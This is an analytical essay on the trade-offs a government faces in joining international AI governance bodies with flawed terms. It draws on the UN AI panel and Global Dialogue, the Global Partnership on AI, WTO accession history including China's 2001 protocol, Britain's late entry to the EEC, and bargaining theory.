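# Joining an international AI oversight body with flawed terms: early membership against the cost of its defects

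## What joining means and which AI bodies exist

An international AI oversight body is an institution that sets standards for artificial intelligence, assesses or verifies whether its members comply, or convenes them to respond to risks. Governments have founded several since 2024 and have proposed more. A state that joins one normally has to accept the founders' rules. Some of these may be flawed terms, meaning rules on seats, votes, scope, duties, money or enforcement that the state has reason to think unfair or ineffective. The state then has to weigh the influence and benefits of early membership against the disadvantages of those terms, and against its outside option, which is whatever it could obtain without joining. By joining, it also makes the rules look more acceptable, as each additional member does.

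Developing countries faced this choice at the United Nations in June 2025, when diplomats were drafting the terms of two new bodies, a scientific panel to assess AI and an annual conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Global Partners Digital, in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), reported that the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, would not support the draft as it stood. They wanted arrangements that put help for developing countries first and kept governments, rather than companies or campaigners, in the lead. But refusing risked losing a forum that many countries wanted. Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that many countries had already found unequal structures painful to correct in areas such as international tax and sovereign debt, and saw a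 UN forum as a way to avoid a repeat. The UN General Assembly adopted the terms without a vote on 26 August as Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

### The legal steps

International organisations with their own legal powers are usually based on a treaty, and states enter treaties in stages. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules, and each treaty's final clauses add details.

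A state first signs the treaty, which normally obliges it only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory agrees to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. Months or years can pass between the two, and some signatories never ratify. China hosted the signing of the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement in July 2026 and ratified it that autumn (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*). A treaty begins to bind the states that have ratified it when it enters into force. Drafters commonly set a minimum number of ratifications for this, so a state can be a founding signatory of an organisation that does not yet legally exist.

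A founding member joins when the body is created, by whatever cut-off the founding text sets. Accession means joining later. It often has the same legal effect as ratification, but some organisations, such as the World Trade Organization, let existing members negotiate the terms of each applicant's entry. Unless the treaty forbids it, a state may also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the legal effect of some provisions for that state. Observers attend and usually speak, but they have no vote and mostly don't have a member's duties. Withdrawal generally requires notice. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention allows a state to leave only if the parties intended to permit this or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

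Much of AI governance bypasses these steps. The UN panel and the Dialogue rest on a General Assembly resolution, so every UN member was included from the start, and none can ratify the arrangement or withdraw from it. A government that dislikes the terms can vote against them, send a junior official, or withhold funding. Summit declarations and pledges require only a signature. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that treaties would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term and that non-binding agreements would come first. Such agreements are easy to join and leave, so a government gains less leverage by threatening to leave.

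### Six ways to answer the offer

A government can join as a founder and help settle matters that the founding texts leave open, such as procedure and staffing, or it can join later, after seeing the body at work. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten partners, including Germany and the European Union, joined the US-led supply-chain initiative Pax Silica in June 2026, six months after its launch.

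A government can join conditionally, by entering a reservation or by tying its participation to a concession. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion piece in The Indian Express, recommends that India enter any open framework but make oversight conditional on fair access to computing power and models. A more cautious government can observe the proceedings without a vote.

The Group of 77 and China held out for changes in June 2025. The text that passed in August reserves one of the two co-chair posts in each body for a developing country and includes a paragraph on capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, computing power and institutions that poorer states lack. It is hard to tell from outside the negotiations whether the refusal produced either provision.

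The last option is to back a rival body. One version of this is what Carnegie calls forum shopping, in which a state dissatisfied with one institution turns to a friendlier one. States can often belong to several bodies at once, but only if the great powers tolerate it. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not be in both its camp and China's.

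### What can be wrong with the terms

Complaints about the terms of AI bodies fall into six kinds.

Composition refers to who is represented in a body. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of state, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. It has no members from civil society or academia, and *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an open letter protesting their absence. States have the same complaint about groups of rich countries. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, were not represented in any of seven major AI initiatives, a figure that *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) repeats.

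Majority and consensus rules can fail in opposite ways. Where each state has one vote, a majority can adopt a text over the objections of the states whose cooperation it most needs. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Western delegations objected most to its provisions on sharing technology, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Under a consensus rule, a few states can block a decision. The UN's expert group on cyber security deadlocked that way in 2016–17, and the Assembly ended up with two parallel groups, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States.

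A defect of scope leaves out something the body would need to cover. The General Assembly confined both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. Global Partners Digital objected during drafting that this could exclude systems with both civilian and military uses. UN Secretary-General António Guterres conceded the difficulty at the Dialogue's opening, saying that AI "does not respect that line" (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

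Duties are unequal when some members have obligations that others don't. The Indian Express piece points out that China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. A regime that governed only Western developers would burden them while leaving their Chinese competitors' models unregulated. Unequal duties are not always a defect, though. Inspections limited to the most capable systems would fall almost entirely on American and Chinese companies, but one can argue that this is justified because those systems pose the gravest risks.

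In practice, participation depends on funding. The General Assembly told the UN to staff the panel and the Dialogue from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions for the rest, including travel for delegates from developing countries. Contributions must be public, which helps limit hidden influence, but a delegation that finds no donor may still be unable to attend.

Enforcement is the most common weakness. The Indian Express piece describes all international AI governance, from the OECD's principles to the UN panel, as "vocabulary without obligation". Oweke is slightly less critical of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, saying they mobilised attention and money but struggled to produce coordinated, lasting results.

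Before acting on any of these complaints, a government needs to know whether the term is unfair to itself or makes the body useless to everyone. If a poor country cannot afford to send delegates, for example, the conference still works for those who attend, and the excluded country can ask for a specific remedy, such as a travel fund. If it gets part of what it wants, it may sensibly accept the remaining unfairness. A country that refuses to join in such a case is either bargaining or has judged that the drawbacks of membership outweigh its benefits.

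Now suppose the body cannot find out whether anyone complies. A travel fund or an extra seat would give the objector a better place in an institution that does not reduce the risk. The reason to refuse in this case is the effect that joining has on others. Global Partners Digital feared that the UN bodies might end up "legitimising a model of AI governance that lacks genuine participation or accountability". But such a body also asks little of its members and may still do some good. The Indian Express piece argues that the UN's unenforced cyber norms at least built habits of consultation. A single term can also be defective in both ways, since an exemption for a powerful state is unfair to the others and may defeat the body's purpose.

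Some governments object to a body's existence rather than its terms, so no redrafting will satisfy them. The history of the UN panel includes examples of all these complaints.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Both bodies originate in the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024. Under Resolution 79/325, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. It reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and publishes one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue meets annually for up to two days and brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. It produces a summary written by its two co-chairs. Neither body can make rules or require developers to provide information.

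The method for choosing panel members was disputed from the drafting stage. An early draft included an independent appointment committee, and Global Partners Digital complained when the next version moved towards selection by states. In the final scheme, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends a list of candidates for the General Assembly to appoint. The list must balance regions and genders, include at most two people of any one nationality or affiliation, and exclude UN employees. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people applied. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), three UN organisations reviewed them: the ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

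Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly appointed all of them on 12 February. The United States had asked for a vote, which Mexico and others regretted. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 of the 193 members had no recorded vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

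The two dissatisfied governments that explained themselves had different complaints. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, a Russian expert who, its delegate said, had close links with Russian state institutions, including a management role in a state-owned bank. Abstention was a measured way to register that objection. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and her mission also criticised the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. Better procedure could have answered the complaint about transparency but not the one about mandate. The vote did not change the list of members, which includes two Americans, the most that the rules allow for one country. Washington does not control those seats, since members sit in a personal capacity, but its opposition did not keep American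 scientists off the panel.

The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts the figures at over 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Even by the lower count, participation was far broader than in the G7 or the OECD.

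The panel presented its first report there. The report found, among other things, that computing power is concentrated, with the United States holding about 75% of the capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies, saying that this would politicise the evidence.

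States agreed on less than the co-chairs' summary might suggest. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence": AI holds promise if states weigh it against the risks; gaps in infrastructure and skills need investment; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and nobody can govern AI alone. The EJIL: Talk! analysis of the individual statements found a sharper division. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay grounded their positions in human rights law, whereas the statements of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. According to the analysis, access to the technology was the only recurring theme on which commitments seemed possible. In the written consultations before the session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most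 other groups put safety first. A state that joins the Dialogue mainly to reduce the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, will therefore find that most governments there have other priorities.

The terms could be revised fairly soon. The second session will be held in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs will then consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. The resolution schedules the review for the Assembly's eighty-second session, and Oweke expects it between October 2027 and August 2028. Members could then renew the two bodies, end them, or go further and start work on a legal instrument. For a government that finds the present terms weak, the chance to change them is a better reason to attend than anything the Dialogue has produced so far.

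### The American rejection of central control

The February vote reflected a broader US position. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The United States then skipped the Dialogue's ceremonial launch, although Microsoft and Meta took part, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Kratsios repeated the rejection in Delhi in February 2026, and a State Department official did so at the Pax Silica summit in June. Trump did the same before the General Assembly in September. The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White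 House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

American officials have given several reasons for rejecting global AI governance. They say elected representatives should write the rules for their own people. According to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*, Kratsios argued in Delhi that bureaucratic oversight and central control would spoil the benefits of adopting AI. The American mission to the UN added in February that authoritarian governments might steer an international body towards their own model of surveillance.

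The UN panel and the Dialogue are not "centralised control", because neither has power over anyone. It is more reasonable to worry that they might lead to it, since the coming review could open the way to a treaty. But the position does not explain how to deal with a dangerous system in another country's jurisdiction, which national legislation does not reach. At the same Security Council meeting in September 2026, Bengio described a threat that no member could contain alone, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of grave risks from their own industry's technology, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

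The United States still cooperates in some ways. Kratsios said that it supports international dialogue on emerging technologies. It sent a White House adviser to speak in Geneva, at working level, and it agreed with China to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Washington accepts talks but rejects any institution with authority over American developers. This matters to other states assessing a proposed body, because a scientific panel can review published research without American consent, while an inspectorate would need that consent to get access to the country with three quarters of the computing power in the panel's count.

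### The bodies as of December 2026

The main institutions and agreements differ in what they can require of anyone.

| Body or agreement | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | Assesses research; does not bind or verify |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and civil society | Convenes |
| AI for Good Global Commission | About 44 leaders, UN officials and executives | Convenes |
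| OECD principles and UNESCO recommendation on AI | Governments that endorse them | Set non-binding standards |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | G7 governments and participating developers | Voluntary code and company reports |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Institutes from ten countries and the EU | Convenes national testers |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it | Binds its parties; no inspectorate |
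| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, led by China | Treaty-based; convenes and builds capacity |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Non-binding; convenes on supply chains |

No international body inspects frontier AI developers worldwide. The nearest equivalents are national and depend on developers' consent. For instance, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The agreements it announced in May 2026 cover evaluation before release. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging division of labour in which the UN coordinates, standards organisations write technical requirements, governments enforce and independent evaluators check. Who would have the power to enforce any of this across borders remains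 unsettled.

OpenAI's founders suggested filling the gap with a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2023. Guterres supported the idea, but Carnegie found that enthusiasm for a single institution had faded within a year. Enthusiasm has since partly revived. In autumn 2026, twenty countries and the European Union called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, though neither the United States nor China signed. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, sees little hope for now that the two will agree on a binding treaty about the pace of development, and proposes a dedicated standards organisation modelled partly on the boards that govern global finance. A government invited to join a body in the next year or two will probably be considering one of this kind, with its powers still under negotiation and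 at least one of the two leading AI states undecided or opposed.

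## What founding members gain and latecomers pay

The governments that join a new body early write its text, settle its procedure, fill its first posts, divide its costs and choose its first standards. Each task gives them some influence. Some of that influence lasts for decades, and some ends with the first chair's term.

### How early entry turns into influence

A government's bargaining power is greatest before it signs. The sponsors of a new body want governments to join, so a government can trade its consent during drafting for an exemption, a narrower definition or fewer duties. It usually keeps what it wins, because treaties are hard to amend. The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, signed in 1994, requires every member's acceptance to change its article on decision-making. Other changes to members' rights and obligations generally need acceptance by two thirds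 of the members (111 of the 166 it had in 2024), and they bind only those that accept them. A government that might have changed a clause during drafting by persuading one committee has to persuade dozens of other governments afterwards.

Not every founding member helps draft the text, though. A state that signs the finished text on the opening day has had no more say over the wording than one that signs five years later, but it does join in time for the tasks that follow.

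One of these is writing the rules of procedure, which decide who can put an item on the agenda, whether outsiders may speak and when documents become public. In the WTO, the General Council, on which all members sit, writes its own rules and approves those of its main committees. Members can change such rules without going back to their parliaments, but habits form quickly and are hard to break. The WTO still decides by consensus wherever it can, a practice it took from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty it replaced. A custom that a few dozen governments developed after the war therefore applies to every country that has joined since.

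The first posts are formally the shortest-lived advantage of founding membership, since chairs rotate and directors' terms end. But the first director recruits staff who stay longer, and headquarters seldom move. Some posts also stay with one country or region by custom. Every president of the World Bank has been an American and every managing director of the International Monetary Fund a European, although neither institution's treaty requires it.

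The founders' bargain over budget shares fades where contributions follow a formula based on trade or national income, as those figures change. The bargain can last much longer where founders also receive votes, as at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where each founding member holds 600 votes that no later entrant can acquire.

For AI, the first technical standards may matter more than any of this. Once companies have built their testing and reporting around one definition of an incident, or one way of measuring computing power, changing it costs everyone money. Standards can also spread without a treaty. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the G20 then based its own principles on them, and they became the conceptual framework for the Global Partnership on AI. To join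 the partnership today, a country must first adhere to the OECD principles, even if it had no part in writing them.

Founders also take a risk that latecomers avoid. They pay the start-up costs and commit themselves before anyone knows whether the body will work, and if nobody uses it, even a permanent seat is worth very little.

### GATT founders and WTO applicants

Trade offers the best evidence on the disadvantages of joining late, because countries have entered the same system by several routes over more than seventy years. The twenty-three governments that founded the GATT exchanged tariff cuts with one another, and a "grandfather clause" let each of them apply a large part of the agreement only as far as its existing laws allowed. *Committing to Grow* (Brotto, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 60 former colonies and overseas territories later entered by simple notification,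 without making any concessions, while over 40 other countries negotiated their entry. Those talks were mainly about tariffs, and developing countries often had to promise little more than to keep most of their existing tariffs under a ceiling.

The terms became much stricter when the WTO opened in 1995. Existing GATT members could become original members if they accepted the new agreements and submitted lists of commitments. Everyone else has had to join under Article XII, "on terms to be agreed" with the organisation. The article lists no criteria and does not limit what members may ask. Thirty-eight members had joined this way by 2024.

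An Article XII applicant first describes its whole trade regime in a memorandum. Any interested member can then join the working party that examines it, and working parties have had between 17 and 62 members. They send written questions, the applicant replies, and further rounds follow until the members are satisfied. Meanwhile, individual members negotiate with the applicant over tariffs and services. The results go into a single package that everyone has to accept. Brotto and colleagues put the average time from application to entry at 9.3 years, ranging from 2.8 for the Kyrgyz Republic to 19.9 for Seychelles.

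The demands on new members have also grown over time. Bulgaria took on 22 specific obligations in 1996, and Kazakhstan 118 in 2015. Even the poorest applicants have faced greater demands than their predecessors. Under the founding agreement, the least-developed original members had to make only commitments consistent with their needs and capacities. For those joining later, WTO members drew up numerical benchmarks in 2012. The South Centre's *Operationalising the 2002 LDC Accession Guidelines* (2012) compared these benchmarks with the commitments of existing least-developed members. A "bound" tariff is a ceiling that a member promises not to exceed, so a lower figure is a bigger concession.

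| | Least-developed countries already in the WTO (average) | Benchmark for new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Bound tariff on farm goods | 76.1% | 50% |
| Share of non-farm tariffs with a ceiling | 51.6% | 95% |
| Bound tariff on non-farm goods | 42.9% | 35% |

Existing members can argue that a new entrant should offer something in return for immediately benefiting from all the tariff cuts that others have exchanged since 1947. That argument justifies asking for tariff cuts, but rules of conduct that apply to only one member are harder to justify this way, and China received many such rules.

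### China's terms in 2001

China was one of the GATT's 23 founders but lost that status after the civil war. The Nationalist government, by then in Taiwan, withdrew from the agreement in 1950. Beijing never accepted the withdrawal as valid, and the WTO's *Report of the Working Party* records that China asked to resume its old status in July 1986. The talks were still going on when the WTO opened, so China missed the cut-off for original membership and applied under Article XII in December 1995, like any newcomer.

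In *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System*, Qin (2003) compared China's accession protocol with the fifteen that other entrants had signed since 1995. China's ran to 11 pages with nine annexes and incorporated 143 paragraphs of the working party's report, while the others had a standard main text of no more than two pages. Many of China's provisions were "WTO-plus", meaning that they went beyond what the organisation's agreements require of other members. Before China joined, some members had warned that such demands would create two classes of member.

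Two clauses in the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001) exposed Chinese exporters to unusual treatment. Section 15 dealt with dumping, which means selling a product abroad for less than its normal price at home. An importing country that finds that dumping has injured its own industry may charge an extra duty up to the difference. Section 15 let investigators disregard Chinese prices unless the producers could clearly show that market conditions prevailed in their industry. If a bicycle sold for $100 both in China and abroad, an ordinary comparison would show no dumping. But if investigators instead used a price of $150 from a country with higher prices, the importing country could impose a duty of $50.

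Section 16 was a special safeguard, a temporary barrier against a surge of imports. Under the WTO's general rules, a country using a safeguard must show serious injury to its industry and normally has to restrict imports from all sources. Section 16 let a country restrict Chinese goods alone if it showed "market disruption", a lower threshold. The United States used the clause in 2009 to put a 35% tariff on Chinese tyres.

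The safeguard clause expired after twelve years, in December 2013. The key part of the dumping clause expired after fifteen, but governments disagreed about what its expiry meant. China thought that importing countries now had to use Chinese prices. The European Union instead wrote a new test in 2017 that allowed it to disregard prices in any economy with "significant distortions", and China let its legal challenge lapse in 2020. A sunset clause is worth less to a new member if other members can rebuild the same barrier under domestic law.

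Other obligations had no end date. China promised to abolish export taxes on all but a list of products, although WTO rules let most members levy them. It lost disputes over its exports of raw materials in 2012 and rare earths in 2014 partly because of this promise. A latecomer should therefore check a protocol for duties that never expire, which may attract less attention during negotiations than openly discriminatory ones.

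It is uncertain how much of this was a penalty for joining late. China's size and state-run economy alarmed other members, and the GATT had already written special rules for Poland, Romania and Hungary when they joined under central planning. An earlier Chinese entry would probably have come with conditions too. But members could impose the WTO-plus duties only because China needed their consent and they could give it without changing their own obligations.

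### What the accession studies found

In *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?*, Pelc (2011) tested whether China's experience fits a pattern. He compared the concessions that eighteen recent entrants made on each product, using six-digit customs codes to classify the goods. He accounted for how much each country had protected the product before joining and for other features of the country.

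He found that applicants had to open their markets more when those markets were more valuable to existing members' exporters. In an ordinary round of trade talks, a country with a large market can demand something in return for access. During accession the existing members offer nothing new, so a large market only gives them more to ask for. Middle-income countries made the greatest adjustments. Members showed some restraint towards the poorest countries, and the richest had skilled negotiators.

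The product-level data are detailed, but findings about national income rest on only eighteen countries. Still, Pelc's explanation could plausibly apply outside trade. A state with a substantial AI industry and a small diplomatic staff could be in a similar position if it applied late to a body that controlled something valuable, such as access to advanced chips.

Early entrants did not necessarily get the better deal. In *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, Allee and Scalera (2012) studied all countries from 1950 to 2006 and classified members' entry as early, automatic or rigorous. They also recorded how long each accession took, how many rounds of questions the applicant answered and what it promised. The countries that liberalised most in order to join had the largest increases in trade afterwards, especially in the first years, while those that did little or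 nothing to join had no measurable trade gain from membership.

Brotto and colleagues found a similar pattern in economic growth across 150 economies. They measured each applicant's progress on reform by the share of the working party's questions it had answered each year. Applicants that reformed and made deeper commitments grew about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than they otherwise would have, and the gains began before they became members. Other factors could explain some of this growth. Governments already on the way to reform may both grow faster and find it easier to accept demanding terms. Many applicants were also recovering from a slump, with income per head in the Article XII group shrinking by about 2% a year before they applied. Brotto and colleagues used statistical techniques to try to isolate the effect of accession, and the result held. The reforms probably did some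 good, though the size of the benefit is less certain.

These studies do not show that harsh terms are good for latecomers. A tariff cut makes imports cheaper for the country that grants it, and publishing trade rules helps its own firms. Section 15 gave China no such benefit, because it only allowed other countries to tax Chinese goods. A government considering a demanding accession offer can ask whether it would want each change even if membership didn't require it. For an AI body, a requirement to report incidents or to set up a competent testing institute might pass this test, while a rule that lets existing members inspect the newcomer without being inspected in return would fail.

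Trade figures also don't measure everything that founders received. In 1955, for example, the United States obtained an open-ended waiver that let it keep import quotas on farm products, which no applicant to the WTO could have hoped for. Founders gained exceptions and a say over the rules, which may be valuable to a government even if they don't help its exports.

### Britain and the European Economic Community

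Britain chose not to help write the rules of the European Economic Community. When France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries began planning a common market in 1955, Britain sent a trade official to the preparatory talks but withdrew him that November. The government wanted a looser free-trade area that would exclude agriculture and preserve British trade with the Commonwealth. The six countries signed the Treaty of Rome without Britain in March 1957.

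Britain changed its mind within four years and applied in 1961. President de Gaulle of France vetoed that application in January 1963 and a second one in 1967. Britain had chosen to stay out at first, but after 1961 the delay was mostly not its own decision. Any government that plans to wait and see runs the same risk, because joining later usually requires the consent of existing members, who may have reasons to refuse.

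In the meantime, the six built a common agricultural policy that kept farm prices high, put levies on cheaper food from outside and paid for surpluses from a shared budget. After de Gaulle resigned, France agreed to enlargement talks on the condition that the members first settled how to finance this policy permanently. In April 1970 they agreed that the Community would receive all customs duties and farm levies, plus a share of the revenue from value-added tax. On 30 June 1970, the day the entry negotiations opened, the six also agreed on the principle of equal access to one another's fishing waters. The four applicants (Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Norway) had much richer waters than the members did.

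Britain joined on 1 January 1973 and had to accept all of these rules unchanged, though it won some exceptions and time to adjust. Its share of the budget rose in stages, from about 9% in 1973 to about 19% in 1977, New Zealand butter kept some access to the British market, and the entrants could reserve most of their coastal waters for ten years. Norwegian voters rejected similar terms in a 1972 referendum, with fishing among the main reasons.

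The budget cost Britain most. It imported more food and manufactured goods from outside the Community than its partners did, so it collected more duties to hand over. It had few farmers, so it received little from the budget, around 70% of which went to agriculture. By 1980 it was on course to become the largest net contributor, although it was one of the poorer of the nine members.

In 1984 Britain won a partial correction at the Fontainebleau summit. The Community was running out of money and could raise its income only with every member's agreement, so Margaret Thatcher's veto gave her leverage. From then on Britain got back 66% of the gap between its value-added tax payments and what the Community spent in Britain. The formula left out customs duties and farm levies, on which Britain also paid more than its share, and the agricultural policy behind the problem remained.

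Under the rules as they stood, whether a country gained or lost depended more on its economy than on when it joined. Ireland and Denmark joined late, on the same day and under the same rules, but both had large farm exports and gained from the budget. West Germany was a founder, yet it was the largest net contributor.

Joining late mattered in a different way, because it meant that others wrote those rules. As a member in the 1960s, Britain could have resisted a financing system so badly suited to a country that imported its food. It might have won a smaller farm budget or a ceiling on net payments, but probably not a Community designed for British needs, since France regarded a generous farm policy as its condition for opening its market to German industry. British insistence on free trade in 1956 might have prevented any treaty at all. Fisheries show the disadvantage of joining late more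 clearly, because the six agreed on equal access just before countries with a strong interest in opposing it could vote.

A government outside an AI body should watch for the same behaviour. Members have a reason to settle the most contentious questions shortly before new members join, so an applicant benefits if it can secure a freeze on new rules while it negotiates.

### The Global Partnership on AI

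The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) shows what a founder's influence can bring in AI. Canada and France announced the project in 2018 as an International Panel on AI, modeled on the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. By the 2019 G7 summit in Biarritz, every G7 government except the United States supported it. The White House feared that the group would harm American technology firms. The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) reports that France's digital minister, Cédric O, warned that the refusal would help China, and attributes the project's slow start partly to the American absence.

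Washington therefore had bargaining power when it joined as one of fifteen founding members in 2020. According to Brookings, it wanted to shape the body and build a coalition to isolate China. Before joining, it had the body renamed because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC. It also supported placing the secretariat at the OECD and suggested the OECD's principles as the foundation. The most important change concerned the partnership's role. In *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, said American negotiators had worked to make clear that it "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body".

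Canada and France used their position as initiators differently, setting up expert centres in Montreal and Paris that organised nearly all of the substantive work. Brookings found that this left other members with little sense of ownership. They could also hardly fund the work, because one government cannot easily give money to another government's institute. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions to GPAI would be small or voluntary. Brookings estimates that a new body needs at least $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. GPAI had no such guarantee, and its staff changed often.

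GPAI's mission was also unclear. Many of the experts who joined believed they would recommend policy, but the American government and some large European ones insisted that they should only supply practical tools. The experts became frustrated and produced little of use, while the OECD's own network drew up a definition of AI and a way of classifying AI systems. GPAI did nearly double its membership, to 29, which Brookings regards as its clearest success.

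The arrangement broke down in 2023, when members failed to agree on a new contract for hosting the secretariat. A working group considered moving the secretariat out of the OECD or merging with the OECD's AI work, and the members chose the merger. In its concept note for the merger, GPAI (2024) promised all members an "equal footing", with decisions by consensus and a chair or co-chairs chosen each year. In July the OECD (2024) announced the new partnership, which kept the GPAI name and started with 44 members.

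Canada and France thus lost their control after four years, and founders have no formal privileges over other members. Under the note's transitional plan, Slovakia, a non-founder, would share the chair with India, a founder, for the rest of 2024, and Serbia, another non-founder, would be a co-chair in 2025. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026) reports that two founders, South Korea and Singapore, are the co-chairs in 2026. However, the centres in Montreal and Paris, along with a third in Tokyo, kept one privilege, a seat each on the steering group that prepares the partnership's decisions. The note envisaged no new centres.

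GPAI asks very little of latecomers. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, an applicant must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show an active commitment to responsible AI based on human rights, be able to nominate experts and pay €20,000 a year. Existing members decide by consensus. The co-chairs' statement from GPAI (2026) welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia that February, which helped bring the total to 46 countries and the European Union. Some applicants join for the sake of another goal. According to tportal's *Hrvatska ulazi u Globalno partnerstvo za AI*, Croatia's government moved to apply because membership is one of the conditions for joining the OECD. The WTO demands far more of applicants because its members control access to markets that applicants badly want, while GPAI's members control nothing comparable.

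The United States got much more lasting results from joining than Canada and France got from running the centres. GPAI has kept its name, the OECD secretariat and the OECD principles, and each newcomer's application must now conform to those principles. It has also never become a regulator. The United States was not solely responsible for these results, since European governments also didn't want GPAI to regulate and the OECD was the obvious host anyway. The United States did not achieve its wider aim of isolating China, which has since founded its own World AI Cooperation Organization with 37 other countries.

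Washington mainly feared a body that might constrain American companies, and joining was an easy and effective way to guard against that. Governments that had hoped for an AI counterpart to the IPCC fared worse. The country with the most important AI companies joined, but its conditions helped leave the partnership without a clear purpose. Sponsors who offer founder status to a reluctant power should expect it to use that status to limit what the body can do.

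## When staying out improves the terms

A government that dislikes a body's terms can also try to change them from outside, by refusing to join until the sponsors offer something better. This works only if the sponsors need that government and it can manage without the body. In 1982, most of a group of industrial states declined to back a treaty's rules on seabed mining. In 1994 the group won nearly everything it had asked for, though the United States, which had objected most strongly, then failed to join.

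### Why lasting rules invite long standoffs

Governments sometimes spend years failing to reach an agreement that all of them would prefer to having none. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) offers an explanation. Scholars had mostly thought that a long future helps states cooperate, because they can deter each other from cheating by threatening to stop cooperating. Fearon accepted this, but pointed out that states must first choose an agreement, nearly always from several versions, and that the choice matters more the longer the agreement will last. Poor terms in the charter of a permanent organisation may harm a member every year, while the harm from a short-lived deal between central banks to steady a currency is limited.

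His model has two stages. In the first, two states each insist on a different version of the agreement, and both are worse off without one until somebody gives in. In the second, they carry out the winning version, and each can punish the other for cheating. A state that wins by holding out gains the yearly difference between the two versions, added up over the life of the agreement, with later years counting for less. If the difference is worth 1 a year, the total is 10 for a government that discounts the future at 10% a year and 20 for one that discounts it at 5%. The more patient government, with the lower discount rate, therefore gains more from winning, and it also loses less by settling next year instead of this year.

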